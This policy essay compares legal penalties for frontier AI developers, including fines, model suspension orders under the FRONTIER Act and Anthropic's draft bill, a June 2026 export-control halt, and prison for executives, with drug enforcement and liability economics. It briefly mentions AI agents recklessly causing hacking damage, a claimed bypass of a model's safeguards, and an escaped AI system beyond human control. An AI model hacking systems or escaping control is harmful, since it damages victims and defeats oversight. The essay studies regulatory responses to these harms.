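Between 1980 and 2000, the number of people in American prisons for drug offences rose about fifteenfold, yet cocaine became much cheaper. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2004) that harsher punishment had raised cocaine prices by at most about 15%. One would expect a larger effect if imprisoned sellers had not been replaced. Prices are indirect evidence, because production and smuggling costs also changed. But *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014), a review by the National Research Council, treats street drug dealing as the standard example of a crime in which new people quickly replace those sent to prison.

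Removing one frontier AI developer could matter far more than removing one street drug seller, because developers are fewer and harder to replace. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If there were seven and one closed, the country would lose a seventh of them, and a new company might need years to catch up because frontier AI takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and experienced researchers. A city with 1,000 drug sellers loses 0.1% of them when one goes to prison, and somebody else can start the next day because street dealing takes little capital or training.

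A company's researchers, methods and chips still exist after it closes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and named an interim replacement the same day. Most of the staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. If a court closed a laboratory, rivals could similarly hire many of its researchers. Imprisoning an executive would probably remove even less capacity, because a board can appoint a successor quickly.

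Personal penalties for executives would therefore have to work mainly by deterrence. Executives are probably easier to deter than street sellers, since they plan further ahead, keep written records and have more to lose.

### Fines on the company behind the model

The existing AI laws use a product threshold to determine which companies they cover, and can then penalise those companies for violations such as failing to publish a required report or breaking their own risk frameworks.

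Illinois can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so victims cannot sue under it. A company that makes a false statement in good faith has a defence if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. California's SB 53 also leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

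Fault matters at the same stage in the EU, because the Commission can fine a provider only for breaking a duty intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The size of the maximum fine also affects proportionality. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% would come to $600 million. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework likewise proposes penalties that are linked to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

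Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, unless officials set a minimum. A developer that promises to test for ten dangers can be fined if it skips one, but if it had promised to test for only five, it would not face a fine for leaving out the rest.

### Orders to suspend a model

A suspension order applies to a model, whether or not its developer has done anything wrong. Two federal proposals would create the power to issue such orders. In June 2026 the government halted two models, although neither proposal had become law.

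| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill, known as AEGIS | Export-control halt, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The executive branch |
| Grounds | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same | National security |
| Developer's chance to respond | Before the order, unless the danger is too urgent | In court | No formal process beforehand |

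Under the bill text from the US House of Representatives, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

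The Secretary must lift the order once the model no longer poses the danger, for example because the developer has added a safeguard. A mandatory minimum sentence, by contrast, doesn't end early when the prisoner stops being dangerous. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one.

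A company that breaks the order could owe up to $10 million per day, or $300 million for keeping a suspended model running for 30 days. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs somebody else to, could go to prison for up to ten years, so a mistake about the model could lead to a person being punished. The prison term applies to both provisional and final orders, but courts could not review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A defendant would have a strong objection, because the Supreme Court held in a 1987 case about re-entry after deportation that some meaningful review must be available when a criminal penalty depends on an official's earlier decision.

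Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a court's approval even after concluding that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports.

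The June halt began on the 12th, when the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to Lawfare. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government allowed a limited group of vetted users back on 26 June and lifted the controls on the 30th. Access began to return the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

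Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government never published the order. Anthropic did not challenge it in court. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a law firm's commentary, says the government acted because of a claimed way to bypass the safeguards and gave customers no notice, and that criminal penalties compelled Anthropic to comply. The customers had done nothing wrong. Some were using the models to protect computer networks, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration.

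A narrower order might have avoided some of that harm. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels, so network defenders could keep access while others lose it. However, the June order covered only some users and still shut out everyone, because the company could not tell them apart.

It is unclear whether either proposal would stop the government from doing the same again. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only route for halting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could give a different reason. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft would not replace export controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, who printed Cimino's statement in his newsletter, argues officials should be able to halt a model first and debate it afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. In reply to critics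 of the draft, Cimino says a power this substantial needs protection against abuse, but he accepts that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody can use the power.

The two differ partly over how much harm they expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that halting a model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, and that a court needs ten days to decide, so a halt for that time costs $500 million. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, an immediate halt is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster happening in those ten days exceeds 0.5%. For a disaster costing $1 billion, the lowest figure in the bills, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

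### Prison for executives

After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, several politicians proposed holding the people who run AI companies personally responsible. Representative Ro Khanna said that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things should face liability or criminal sanctions (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). In the Fortune opinion piece *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) calls for personal penalties when executives knowingly put the public at risk.

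Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have turned a similar idea into a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison.

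The bill doesn't need a compute threshold, because liability depends on what the agent did and what the people behind it knew. But test results could become evidence against a developer, which might discourage testing. The phrase "had reason to know" limits that problem, since a company that avoided an obvious test could still be liable. The phrase also means that someone could face criminal charges for carelessness, which is a low standard of fault for a crime punishable by prison.

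American law already punishes some executives on a low standard of fault when a product is unsafe. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found signs of rodents in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it. His fine was $50 on each of five counts. A low standard of fault is easier to accept when the penalty is a small fine than when it is years in prison.

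Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violating a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. If a law defined such a ban by a fixed number of operations, it would create the same kind of jump in punishment as the crack thresholds. Of two engineers whose training runs differed by 1%, one could face no penalty and the other 20 years in prison.

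Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, but that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. In September he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

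### Punishing harm instead of drawing lines

Instead of setting thresholds, a legislature could make developers pay only when their models cause harm. A company could not escape liability by training with 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26, and nobody would have to revise a threshold as methods improved. Developers of harmless models would have no extra duties. A developer usually knows its own model better than any official, so it could look for the cheapest way to prevent damage.

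Hawley relies on this incentive when he argues that liability would give AI companies every reason to keep their products safe, although his bill also requires safeguards. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another federal draft that would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, much as makers of ordinary products are.

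Anthropic suggested changes to SB 1047 in 2024 that would have moved enforcement towards harm that had already happened. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* objected that developers could not pay for the worst harms. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion in damage, but not for a $400 billion catastrophe. It argued that such a developer should instead be liable for creating the risk, just as nuclear operators can face penalties before any accident.

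If that developer's model had a 1% chance of causing the $400 billion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $4 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, which would be worth up to 80 times as much to society. The problem shrinks for richer companies. A developer worth $500 billion could pay the whole sum, if someone could prove in court that its model was responsible.

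Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers will cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm that nobody could have paid for.

Additional damages for smaller warning accidents work if catastrophe is unlikely and those accidents are much more common. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $400 billion catastrophe. It could not pay $395 billion of the damage, which is an expected loss of $39.5 million to other people. If the chance of a warning accident is 10%, additional damages of $395 million for that accident would restore the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, and the developer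 could pay them. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1%, the additional damages would have to be $39.5 billion, far more than the developer has. A model might also cause a catastrophe without any warning accident.

A court can imprison an executive even if the company is bankrupt and can't pay. But the threat of prison may not deter an executive who believes that the chance of disaster is tiny, or that a less careful rival will build the model anyway. Prison also can't restore lives lost in an epidemic or bring an escaped system back under human control. The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest for those dangers. It is much weaker for a series of $200 million cyberattacks, where courts can measure the damage and a solvent developer can pay for it.
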